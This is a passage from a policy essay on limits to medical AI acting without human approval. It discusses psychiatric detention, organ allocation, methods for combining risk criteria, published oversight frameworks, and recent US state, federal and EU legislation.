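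People also have a poor record of deciding whom to hospitalize involuntarily. In *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization*, Lavie, Lee and Jacobson (2026) gave five difficult cases to 246 American psychiatrists and trainees. On average they would have detained 48% of the patients, but some would have detained nobody and others everybody. Those with more paternalistic attitudes chose detention more often. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* cites a 1970 review in which statistical predictions about psychiatric patients matched or beat those of clinicians.

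Detention may also harm the people it is meant to protect. In *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy compared patients in one Pennsylvania county who happened to see doctors with different tendencies to detain. Among patients whom some doctors would detain and others would not, detention raised the chance of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. It also raised the chance of a violent criminal charge by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. These results are preliminary. In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, deBoer doubts that chance determined which doctor a patient saw, or that the doctors affected outcomes only through detention. But even if the effect is smaller, a program that predicts danger perfectly could still recommend detaining people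 who would be worse off for it, unless it also predicted the effects of detention.

A program that predicted both would remove most of the risk-based case for a human decision, but two other arguments would remain. The argument from answerability is that a person who loses their liberty is entitled to have someone justify the decision and take the blame if it was wrong, and that software can do neither. Verdicchio and Perin say that software lacks the self-awareness to regard an act as its own, so holding it responsible would be meaningless.

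One reply is that the hospital or manufacturer could answer for the decision instead, since responsibility in medicine is already spread across teams. Omeljančiuk and colleagues respond that each member of a team can explain her own contribution, whereas nobody can reconstruct an opaque program's. This response applies only to opaque programs. A better one is that a company can pay compensation and explain how its program works, but nobody there has considered whether this patient should go home. Few people would mind this lack of individual judgment in an eye test, but a detained patient is disputing that very question.

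The argument from dignity is that vulnerable people are entitled to have another person make some of the decisions about them. Omeljančiuk and colleagues draw on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who saw another's suffering as a call that demands a response. They argue that software can process signs of suffering but cannot perceive them as a call, so delegating this responsibility to software could violate the patient's dignity. Stated this generally, the argument would seem to count against insulin pumps too. It also compares software with an attentive doctor, when the real alternative may be a doctor who has only four minutes and barely looks at the patient.

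A narrower version of this argument is more convincing. A psychiatric patient facing detention is often awake and objecting, and can give reasons the decision-maker hadn't considered. People are about to use force against them, so they should have a chance to persuade a person with the power to stop it. A language model could also take in objections and change its output, so the argument depends on whether it matters that the listener is human. No clinical trial could settle that, but many people would feel wronged by a detention that no human had thought was justified, even if it helped them.

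The need to preserve patients' trust is a weaker argument for leaving a decision to people. If patients believed that a program could have them locked up, some might stop telling clinicians about suicidal thoughts, and their care would suffer. But researchers could test whether this happens, and patients might come to trust a consistent program more than a system in which their liberty depends on who is on duty. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also worry that patients will trust chatbots too readily. Concern about trust can therefore justify only a provisional no-go zone.

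Of the three cases, detention is the strongest candidate for a permanent ban on AI acting alone. Existing law already seems to recognise that accuracy is not the only concern. Lavie and colleagues note that in Italy two doctors must assess the patient and the mayor must then authorise the detention. The mayor is unlikely to improve the diagnosis but can be held accountable for the decision. The person who decides must also have real power to refuse, because if a doctor signs whatever the program recommends, the patient can complain about the doctor but no person has really made the decision.

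The zone should cover decisions to detain someone, but not decisions to leave them free. Software that wrongly sends a suicidal patient home could cause a death, but it has not used force against anyone, so that use should be judged by the risk criteria. Software could also advise on detention and treatment. Hudon (2025), in *A hybrid fuzzy logic–Random Forest model to predict psychiatric treatment order outcomes*, built a model to predict whether a Quebec court will fully grant an order for involuntary treatment. This might help a hospital prepare its case, but the court would still have to make the ruling, even if the forecast were perfect.

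### Choosing who gets an organ

Organ allocation is the strongest case against requiring people to make every life-and-death value judgement one patient at a time. Since 2002, the United States has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by a score, calculated from blood tests, that estimates how soon they are likely to die without a transplant. A surgeon can decline a liver on a patient's behalf, but doctors don't decide for each liver which patient deserves it more. This seems fairer than letting each surgeon argue for their own patients.

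The score applies a value judgement that people made. They decided that urgency should count, published the formula and can change it, and a patient can check the calculation. A language model that chooses between two patients, however, has to supply the priorities itself.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave several models 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, past drinking or number of dependants. Like most people, the models tended to favour younger patients and lighter drinkers. But Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, while most people preferred those with more. People went against the majority choice 17% of the time, and the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when given the option. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models put equal distribution of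 resources ahead of benefit to patients, though the study did not compare them with human experts.

Newer models may have different priorities, and Dickerson and colleagues brought their models closer to people's choices by training them on a small number of human decisions. But matching a survey doesn't give a model the authority to choose. Even if most respondents want to penalise drinkers, a transplant authority could reject that after hearing from doctors and patients. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time also hides how much people disagree.

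Many future systems will fall between a simple formula and a free choice. An authority might decide to rank patients by the extra years of life a transplant would give them, then use a complex model to estimate those years. Because the authority has chosen the aim, the risk criteria apply to the model's accuracy, fairness and openness to challenge. Even with perfect estimates, this ranking could add to the disadvantage of poorer patients, who may gain fewer years because poverty has damaged their health. Whether to correct for this is a question of values that the authority should decide, not the model.

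Organ allocation therefore supports a standing no-go zone only for software that sets its own priorities. Software that applies a rule people have adopted can rank patients without a clinician approving each case, if it passes the risk criteria. Someone on the waiting list has no prior claim to a particular organ, and applying the same rule to everyone on the list is a way of respecting them all. A legislature could adopt a rule for detention too, but detention takes away a liberty that the patient already has, and the patient may raise a point in reply that the people who wrote the rule never considered.

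## How can the criteria be combined into a decision?

A regulator may find that the five criteria conflict. A program that sets chemotherapy doses might be very accurate and work equally well for every group of patients, yet its rare mistakes could be fatal. There are three main ways to combine the criteria: adding up a weighted score, basing the decision on the criterion with the worst rating, or asking yes-or-no questions in a fixed order.

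### Weighted scores

With a weighted score, a committee marks each use of AI on several criteria, multiplies each mark by a weight and adds up the results. Models like this are the most widely used form of multicriteria analysis in health decisions, according to *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment*. One advantage is that anyone can see the weights and argue about them.

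In a weighted score, a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another. This can be sensible when a hospital manages its stock. *Classification of medicines and materials in hospital inventory management* describes a manager who was willing to accept a loss on cost for a gain on criticality. Such a trade-off is much less sensible when the weakness is a risk of death for patients.

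Suppose a committee marks programs out of 10 on each criterion, where 10 is safest, and lets a program act unsupervised if its overall score is at least 7. Accuracy counts for 50% of the score, and recoverability and fairness count for 25% each. The chemotherapy program gets 10 for accuracy, 0 for recoverability and 9 for fairness, so it scores 7.25 and passes, even though it could give a fatal overdose. A program that books follow-up blood tests gets 6, 9 and 6, so it scores 6.75 and fails.

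The committee could give recoverability more weight. With a pass mark of 7, a zero on one criterion guarantees failure only if that criterion's weight is above 30%. At most three criteria can have a weight that high, because four would add up to more than 100%. Giving recoverability that much weight would also rule out the automatic defibrillator, which deserves a zero for it too.

Weighing one thing against another can work when both are measured in the same unit, as in the earlier defibrillator example, which compared deaths with deaths. But marks for accuracy and recoverability have no common unit, so the committee has no good way to decide how many points of one are worth a point of the other.

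Hospitals often multiply scores instead of adding them. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a process could fail, then multiplies each failure's scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 48 used this method. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that the scores only rank failures, so multiplying them is meaningless. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for difficulty of detection gets the same product (192) as one scored 8, 3 and 8, although the second is far more severe. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second.

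They also compared the possible failures listed by two English hospital teams with 22 incidents that staff had reported involving the same two antibiotics. Nine were of kinds the teams had not listed, and seven of those were omitted doses. A formula cannot correctly weight a failure that nobody thought of, and omissions seem especially easy to forget.

The car industry has moved away from multiplying scores together. Quality Digest, a trade publication, reports that the industry's newer manual uses a table that gives most weight to severity, then to how often a failure occurs, then to detection.

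### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with a scale for how often something goes wrong and another for how bad it would be. Each cell has a label such as low, medium or high risk. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, identified four faults:

- Matrices are coarse. A typical one may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.
- They can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.
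- Their categories can't show an organisation how best to divide its safety budget.
- The ratings depend on personal judgement, so two people can rate the same hazards in opposite ways.

The second fault is worst when severe events are rarer than mild ones. Suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, that "high" means above 0.5, and that the two always add up to 0.75. Risk is frequency multiplied by severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 has a risk of 0.035, and the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales has a risk of 0.14, four times as large, but the matrix rates it low. Every hazard that this matrix rates medium has a smaller risk than every hazard it rates low. In medical AI, severe errors may well be rarer than mild ones, because developers try hardest to prevent the worst errors.

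Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The infections in the "low" category differed in risk by a factor of 1,000. The matrix still ranked the real infections correctly, and it made errors only when the researchers added invented hazards that fitted the same trend. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. That seems fair, though the test depends on severity values that the researchers chose themselves.

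### When the worst criterion decides

Under a worst-criterion rule, the chemotherapy program fails however accurate it is, because its errors are irreversible. European device law classifies products by a similar rule. If several rules apply to a device, the strictest decides its class, according to Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*. A guide from BSI, the British standards body, lists automated external defibrillators and closed-loop systems in Class III, the highest class. This works well because Class III devices get closer scrutiny rather than a ban.

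If the worst rating led to a no-go zone instead, the rule would forbid the defibrillator, because a wrong shock can kill. The rule does not account for the device's accuracy. In *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, a device used in real resuscitations detected 94.9% of the rhythms that needed a shock and withheld a shock in at least 99.3% of other cases. The rule also does not account for what happens without the device. *Reliability of old and new ventricular fibrillation detection algorithms* estimates that about a third of people with the most common kind of sudden cardiac arrest could survive with timely defibrillation.

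A worst-criterion rule also gets stricter as criteria are added. If an assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a safe use on each of five criteria, and the mistakes are independent, the use has a 41% chance of failing overall.

For robots and other AI that physically acts on patients, Liu and Liu propose a milder version of the rule. The AI must be competent, but what it may do also depends on whether people could recover from its credible failures. If they couldn't, the hospital restricts the AI, has it redesigned or refuses to authorise it. Redesign is useful where it can make failures recoverable. A robot that turns patients in bed could move more slowly so that a nurse has time to stop it, but no redesign could make a defibrillator's shocks reversible.

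### Questions in a fixed order

Doctors at a Michigan hospital sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, though only about 25% needed to be there. According to *The power of simplicity*, the hospital first gave the doctors a chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator. Their decisions improved, but they disliked using a tool they didn't understand. Two researchers then replaced the chart with three yes-or-no questions, beginning with whether the electrocardiogram showed a certain anomaly.

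Psychologists call such a series a fast-and-frugal tree. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* explains that it consists of a few questions in a fixed order, and that at least one answer to each ends the process. Once a bad answer has ended the process, a good answer to a later question can't make up for it. The tree can also treat a severe error differently in an emergency, which a worst-criterion rule can't do.

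The main weakness of fast-and-frugal trees is that their results depend heavily on the early questions. *Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees* describes a tree used to predict delirium in 394 surgical patients. Its first question alone classified more than 52% of them as likely to become delirious, but about two thirds of those patients never did. The whole tree identified 84% of the patients who became delirious but correctly ruled out delirium in only 46% of the others.

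A decision can also combine scores with questions. *Proactive Risk Assessment of Blood Transfusion Process, in Pediatric Emergency* multiplies severity by probability, which gives an unlikely catastrophe the same 4 points as a frequent minor event. The team then asks whether the step is a weak point, whether a safeguard exists and whether staff would detect the failure. The answers can distinguish two hazards that have the same score.

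### What the published frameworks rest on

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change as AI becomes more autonomous. Several proposals from 2026 try to fill that gap.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) gives clinicians a traffic-light scheme for classifying uses of AI. Green covers tasks such as drafting patient leaflets. Yellow covers risk alerts and diagnostic suggestions, which need local testing and mandatory human review. Red covers autonomous diagnosis, autonomous prescribing and unsupervised triage, which clinicians should avoid without formal evidence and governance, so it is close to a provisional no-go zone. The colours are based on expert judgement about potential harm. They are easy to remember, but the scheme doesn't specify how much evidence would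 make a red use acceptable.

*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into three tiers according to how much harm an error could do, whether the resulting decision is reversible, and how much independent judgement the clinician needs. Six specialists reviewed literature up to January 2025 and discussed the tiers until they agreed. The third tier includes drug dosing, ventilator settings, triage, prognosis and end-of-life decisions. Devanand and colleagues would discourage routine use of language models for these tasks, even in an advisory role, which is stricter than barring AI from acting alone. They call the framework hypothesis-generating and say it is not ready to guide practice.

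*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) comes closest to an ordered procedure for combining the criteria. A hospital divides its work into small tasks and gives each a provisional tier. It then checks each task for severe harm, irreversibility or urgency, uncertainty, and risk of bias, any of which can lead to stricter review. Scheduling follow-up appointments under a protocol may be automatic, while final diagnosis and chemotherapy dosing may not be delegated at all. Pan and colleagues describe these tiers as examples for hospitals to adapt. Applied literally, the rule against delegating final diagnosis would forbid the eye-screening system IDx-DR.

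Liu and Liu propose an "autonomy safety case" to accompany their scale from A0 to A4. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For a clinic's prescription-renewal program, it might include the claim that the program never renews a drug without a recent kidney test, along with the results of trials at that clinic. It would also list remaining risks, such as tests done at another hospital, and the conditions under which the program must stop, such as a failed laboratory connection. Writing a safety case makes people state their assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

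The most explicit rule comes from software security. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets the highest permitted level of autonomy for each action using five properties:

- Consequence is how much harm a wrong action would do.
- Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it.
- Time-criticality is whether the decision must come sooner than a competent person could review it.
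- Verifiability is whether an independent check exists.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker could influence the action.

AI may act fully on its own only if its actions can be undone quickly and automatically, the consequences are minor, there is a strong independent check, and exposure to attack is low. When there is time for an informed review, a person must approve any action that is hard to undo or could have severe consequences. When there isn't time, software may act within limits that an accountable person has set in advance, provided the action is reversible or has a strong independent check.

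Verifiability is the most useful idea here for medicine, because a second program may miss the same errors the first one makes. Suppose a program makes errors in 2% of cases, and a checking program misses 10% of errors in general. If the two fail independently, 0.2% of cases end in an uncaught error. If the checker misses half of this program's errors, 1% of cases do, which is five times as many. Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio instead of assuming that products from different companies fail independently.

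The rule can't be applied to medicine unchanged, though. Ghanem says that actions inside the preset limits must be reversible, and that the machine may not take urgent actions outside them. This would forbid the defibrillator. The rule is more reasonable in software, where failing to act usually does less harm than the loss of a human life.

None of these five proposals includes evidence that hospitals using it harm fewer patients. Ghanem states the central claims as hypotheses and describes how to test them, and Liu and Liu ask for independent evaluation. The proposals agree that severity and reversibility matter, but they draw on overlapping ideas and two of them share authors, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

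### One possible procedure

The procedure below combines the criteria with parts of these frameworks. It is a synthesis, not an established standard, and nobody has tested it.

1. Define the use. State the task, the patients, the setting and the exact action that takes effect without approval. Treat opposite decisions, such as making a referral and refusing one, as separate uses. If the developer can't do this, the use is a provisional no-go zone.
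2. Compare it with the care patients would otherwise get, including how long they would wait. If neither they nor anyone else would gain, a clinician keeps the decision, at least provisionally. Other patients can gain if the software frees staff to treat them.
3. Ask whether an error could cause death or lasting harm. Include errors that someone could provoke on purpose and faults that could affect many patients. If no such harm is plausible, go to test 7.
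4. Ask whether someone would notice a severe error and put it right in time. If so, whatever makes that rescue possible becomes a condition of acting alone. If not, the software must have shown its benefit in real patients, not just on past records. Otherwise the use is a provisional no-go zone.
5. Ask whether a reviewer would prevent more harm than review would cause. Use a measured catch rate if possible, and count the harm of the delay, of correct actions that reviewers block and of taking staff from other patients. If review does more good, the use is a provisional no-go zone.
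6. Ask whether anyone must be able to follow the model's reasoning, for instance because the errors are too rare for testing to find. If so, require an interpretable model, and set a provisional no-go zone until one exists or testing can take its place.
7. Check each group of patients. The software should meet a minimum standard for the group, or at least do better than the care that group would otherwise get. Where nobody has shown this, set a provisional no-go zone for that group only.
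8. Ask whether any objection would remain if the software never made a mistake. If so, the use is a standing no-go zone.

Test 8 applies even to a use that has already failed an earlier test, so that developers know whether better evidence could lift the limit. It comes last so that the regulator knows by then what patients would lose.

The defibrillator passes even though nobody can rescue a patient from a fatal shock, because it has evidence from real resuscitations and waiting for human review would kill many more people than the review would save. Its results in children show how test 7 works. In *Automated external defibrillator*, the software missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms in children and wrongly advised a shock for 3 of 1,515 non-shockable ones. Missing about one in ten is worrying, but a child whose only alternative is to wait for an ambulance is still much better off with the device.

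### Six uses

The answers depend on the details, so each use in the table has a narrow definition:

- Blood pressure tablets: software renews prescriptions for adults with stable results, at a clinic where a doctor would take three weeks.
- Chest X-rays: software reports outpatients' films that it rates as normal with high confidence, at a hospital short of radiologists.
- Insulin: a closed-loop pump adjusts doses for someone with type 1 diabetes who can respond to its alarms.
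- Chemotherapy: software that its developer has tested only on past records sets doses and releases them.
- Chatbot: the software decides alone that someone who has mentioned suicide doesn't need human help.
- Ventilation: software orders its withdrawal from a patient who never delegated that decision.

The first three uses cover only groups for whom the developer has shown that the software works. A question mark means two careful assessors could disagree, and a dash means an earlier answer made the test unnecessary.

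| Use | 2. Would anyone gain? | 3. Severe error possible? | 4. Rescue in time? | 5. Review does more good? | 6. Reasoning needed? | 7. Groups covered? | 8. Standing reason? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure tablets | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No? | No | Yes | No | May act alone |
| Normal chest X-rays | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No? | No | Yes | No | May act alone |
| Insulin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | May act alone |
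| Chemotherapy doses | Yes? | Yes | No | – | – | – | No? | Provisional no-go zone |
| Suicidal patient and chatbot | Yes? | Yes | No | – | – | – | No? | Provisional no-go zone |
| Withdrawing ventilation | No | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Standing no-go zone |

For the tablets, a small disagreement about how many dangerous approvals doctors catch could reverse the decision. In the earlier example of 100,000 renewals, ten dangerous approvals would cause serious harm. Suppose that the wait is two weeks instead of three and seriously harms six people. If doctors catch half of the dangerous approvals, review would prevent five cases of harm, so the software should act alone. If they catch 70%, it would prevent seven, so a doctor should sign. The clinic could settle this by measuring its doctors' catch rate. The decision also depends on the drug, because few people would deceive a program to get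 blood pressure tablets, but some would to get opioids.

The X-ray result is also fragile. Ten of the 130 films ChestLink would have cleared in the Danish study were abnormal. The hospitals' radiologists might find about seven of these, judging by their reports on abnormal films in general, or fewer if the software's misses are subtle. Reading all 130 would take them more than four hours at two minutes per film. Assessors might disagree about whether that time would be better spent on scans from sicker patients.

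They could also disagree about rescue. A doctor who sees the patient again might order another X-ray, or might trust the normal report and look no further. If the doctor is more likely to trust the report, the use fails test 4, because the Danish researchers worked from past films. The regulator would then set a provisional no-go zone for a product that already has European certification.

With chemotherapy, the dispute is over what kind of limit to set. Pan and colleagues treat dosing as something a hospital may not delegate. They have some reason to, because a higher dose may improve the chance of survival but risk permanent numbness in the fingers, and a violinist might weigh those differently from most people. But the patient could settle that trade-off with her doctor first and leave only the calculation to software. In that case, good evidence from real patients could eventually justify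 lifting the limit.

Separating opposite decisions matters most for the chatbot. As with cancer referrals, it should be allowed to call in a human on its own, but not to decide that no human is needed, because the person may close the app before anyone notices a mistake. Assessors could still disagree about what help the person would get without the chatbot. If a crisis line answers within a minute, there is no point in having the chatbot decide. If nobody will answer before morning, the chatbot should probably keep talking while it tries to reach someone, but that is a different use and needs its own assessment.

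Applying the criteria takes time that hospitals may not have. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in hospital care for children and adolescents proposed 19 processes for a structured risk assessment over six months. They completed eight and dropped seven for lack of time. A regulator could reduce the work by answering the questions about severity, interpretability and standing reasons once for the whole country. Hospitals would then check only what varies between them, such as how long patients wait, how well reviewers catch errors and who is available to rescue a patient.

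## What have lawmakers and professional bodies put off limits?

Few lawmakers have worked through a list of questions like this one. Most of the limits they have set cover one profession, such as psychotherapy, or one kind of decision, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. In the United States, older laws also restrict what AI can do alone. Pharmacists may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of someone licensed to prescribe it, and most software that diagnoses or treats patients by itself needs FDA authorisation. A company that wants its program to prescribe needs a state to change or waive a rule, so some of the newest proposals would remove limits instead of adding them.

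### Therapy in Illinois and California

Illinois has one of the strictest limits now in force. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and supporting tasks such as keeping records, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

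The rule on treatment plans is an ordinary limit on AI acting alone. The rule on emotions goes further, since it stops AI from detecting distress even to tell the therapist. That is hard to justify by any of the five criteria. If a program detected that a client sounded more hopeless than last week, the therapist could ask the client about it. The rule may exist because software that infers emotions from faces has a poor scientific record. That is a reason to wait for better evidence, but the Act doesn't specify any evidence that would lift the limit.

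The Act also leaves a large gap because it covers only services offered as therapy. It probably doesn't apply when someone tells a general chatbot about suicidal thoughts, if the company never presented the chatbot as a therapist.

California's legislature passed a more flexible rule, SB 903, at the end of August 2026, by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The session has since ended, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

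Under the final text, as Nonalgorithmic summarises it, AI would have needed a licensed professional's review and approval to do any of five things:

- make a therapeutic decision
- hold a therapeutic conversation with a patient
- produce an assessment, diagnosis, recommendation or treatment plan
- detect an emotion or mental state
- carry out triage or screening.

The bill would have made two exceptions. It would have let AI talk with patients on its own, but not make the therapeutic decision, if the FDA had authorised it for that use and it complied with federal privacy law. AI could also have scored a standard questionnaire and sent the score to a professional, but not used the score to judge how urgently the person needed care. According to a CalMatters digest, the bill would also have banned advertising psychotherapy delivered by a companion chatbot. State licensing boards could have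 enforced the bill, according to the Medical Board of California (2026).

Supporters of California's SB 903 worried that unsupervised AI could cause severe harm. An analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), cites overreliance on "AI therapists" and cases in which chatbots' advice had tragic outcomes. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* notes that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health professionals. Padilla, who wrote the bill, cited this shortage to explain why people turn to chatbots, but it is also the best argument against the bill. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that it would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools.

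The FDA exception was a good idea because it made the ban on autonomous conversation provisional. A company could have it lifted by producing evidence, but people would still make therapeutic decisions. The triage rule was cruder because it seems to have restricted calling in a human as well as deciding that none was needed. If a user became suicidal at three in the morning, the chatbot might have needed a professional's approval before calling for help. A new bill could let AI call in a human on its own and reserve for professionals only the decision not to.

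On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which addressed protection for clinicians who override decision-support software, and signed two other bills, AB 1979 and SB 503. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), professional judgement stays with clinicians in California, but the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm did not become law. Mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had disagreed with an AI's correct flag, so clinicians who have the final say but lack those protections have a reason to go along with the software.

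Utah already has a law on mental health chatbots, which relies mainly on disclosure. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* reports that these chatbots must identify themselves as AI at the start and whenever a user asks, and that companies generally may not sell users' data. The law otherwise allows the chatbots to talk to users without a clinician. Disclosure helps people decide how far to trust a chatbot, but a person in crisis may be unable to judge this.

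### Insurers may approve care by machine but not refuse it

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision and consider the patient's circumstances. The rule does not stop software from approving a request by itself.

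This is the clearest case of a legislature treating approval and refusal as separate uses of AI. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment. The limit therefore rests on severity and on accountability, because a patient who is refused can identify a person who made the decision. The WISeR pilot in Texas supports this limit, since clinicians there approved many of the requests that the AI had not.

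The protection depends on what the professional does. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Although a person signed every denial, a doctor can hardly consider a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds, so a review like that should fail California's test. To find such reviews, regulators would have to check how long they take.

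### Utah's three classes

Utah's draft bill is the most general attempt so far to regulate autonomous action across medicine. Slides from the State of Utah had listed the lack of a definition separating autonomous from assistive AI among the state's regulatory gaps. The draft of November 24, 2026, which the state's AI office wrote with Representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 session, supplies one. Nonalgorithmic describes its three classes:

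- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and a licensed provider decides whether anything happens.
- A directive system follows a written protocol that someone has approved, and acts on a patient before any provider has checked the case.
- An integrated autonomous system can make diagnoses, treat patients or write prescriptions with no meaningful review at all.

The delegation boundary, between A2 and A3 on the scale from A0 to A4, separates assistive systems from directive ones. Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, Utah's version of a regulatory sandbox. Under the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code*, such an agreement can let a company use AI in ways a law would otherwise prevent. It can also reduce fines and require safeguards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*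 describes the arrangement as limited and supervised.

Utah's classes depend entirely on human oversight. A program that orders routine cholesterol tests under a protocol would be in the same class as one that changes warfarin doses, although a mistaken dose is far more dangerous than a mistaken test order. Officials could write stricter terms for the warfarin program, but the classes would not require them to. The draft could also cover products that have been on the market for years. IDx-DR diagnoses without a clinician, so on a literal reading every Utah clinic that uses it would need a sandbox agreement. An exemption for uses the FDA has already authorised would fix this, and the AI office has asked for comments.

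Liability may matter more than the classes, because it would give developers a reason to restrain their own software in uses that no regulator had considered. Anyone who controls a system that acts before review could face a malpractice claim as if they were a health care provider. This includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure, constrain or disable the system. The patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, and no sandbox agreement could waive that liability.

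But a hospital that adjusts the software's alarm thresholds to suit its patients might also count as a controller. If so, its lawyers may advise it to keep the factory settings, which could make the software less safe for those patients.

The draft would also require hospitals to record, for every AI tool, which version is running, which class it belongs to, which patients it serves, who must review its output, who is told about failures and who is liable. Hospitals could not make using a tool a condition of employment, which would give clinicians some protection from pressure to go along with the software.

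### What has Washington proposed?

No federal statute bars AI from making specific medical decisions alone, and the recent proposals would not change that. In 2026 the FDA published a nonbinding discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments open until October 19. Nonalgorithmic reports the paper's observation that a conversational device may start by giving a person information and end up telling them what to do.

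In its response to the FDA, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight based on risk. A chatbot's risk can rise within a single conversation. A woman might ask about the side effects of an antidepressant, then say she feels dizzy and ask whether to stop taking it tonight. The first answer is information, but the last is treatment advice that she may follow before speaking to anyone. If a regulator classifies the whole product as informational, nobody will have assessed the riskiest thing it does.

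Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, published a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act on October 29, with comments due on December 1. According to Nonalgorithmic, the bill would have Medicare test payments for AI that does clinical work by itself. Utah's draft would confine such AI to a sandbox, so federal money could encourage a use that a state allows only by special agreement. If Medicare paid for a scan that AI reads alone but nothing extra for a doctor's check, hospitals would also have a reason to drop the check, even if it helped patients.

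The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the House of Representatives, has not become law. A resolution before the AMA describes the bill as exploring whether AI with FDA approval could prescribe drugs.

### Europe, Abu Dhabi and China

The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, explain that most clinical AI is likely to be "high-risk", the second-highest level. Hospitals that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act bans some uses, such as software that secretly manipulates patients into taking their medicine.

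For high-risk medical systems, though, the Act does not require a person to approve each action. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand the system, override it and stop it, to a degree that suits its risk and autonomy. An insulin pump that the user can switch off could meet that standard. The same article generally requires two people to confirm a remote facial identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for a cancer diagnosis.

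The AI Act has been in force since 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Hospitals may need the time, since only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready in a survey cited by Dennstädt and colleagues.

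Their examples also show how hard it is to sort products by type. They list a patient triage algorithm as high-risk and a symptom checker on a hospital's website as limited risk, where the main duty is to tell users they are dealing with AI. But advising someone to stay at home is a triage decision, and no clinician will see the symptom checker's advice. If human oversight is the concern, the symptom checker needs at least as much scrutiny as a tool that nurses use in the emergency department.

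Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are narrower when the decision uses health data. Such a decision requires safeguards for the patient and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The limit applies however accurate the software is, so it is closer than any other rule here to the argument from answerability.

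How much Article 22 forbids depends on the word "solely". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German agency calculating credit scores for banks can be making an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on the score. By analogy, Article 22 might still apply to a hospital where doctors sign whatever the software recommends. Asking how heavily a decision relies on software would be a better test than asking whether a human was present. The exception for consent protects patients less than it seems to, because a patient whose only alternative is a four-month wait has little choice.

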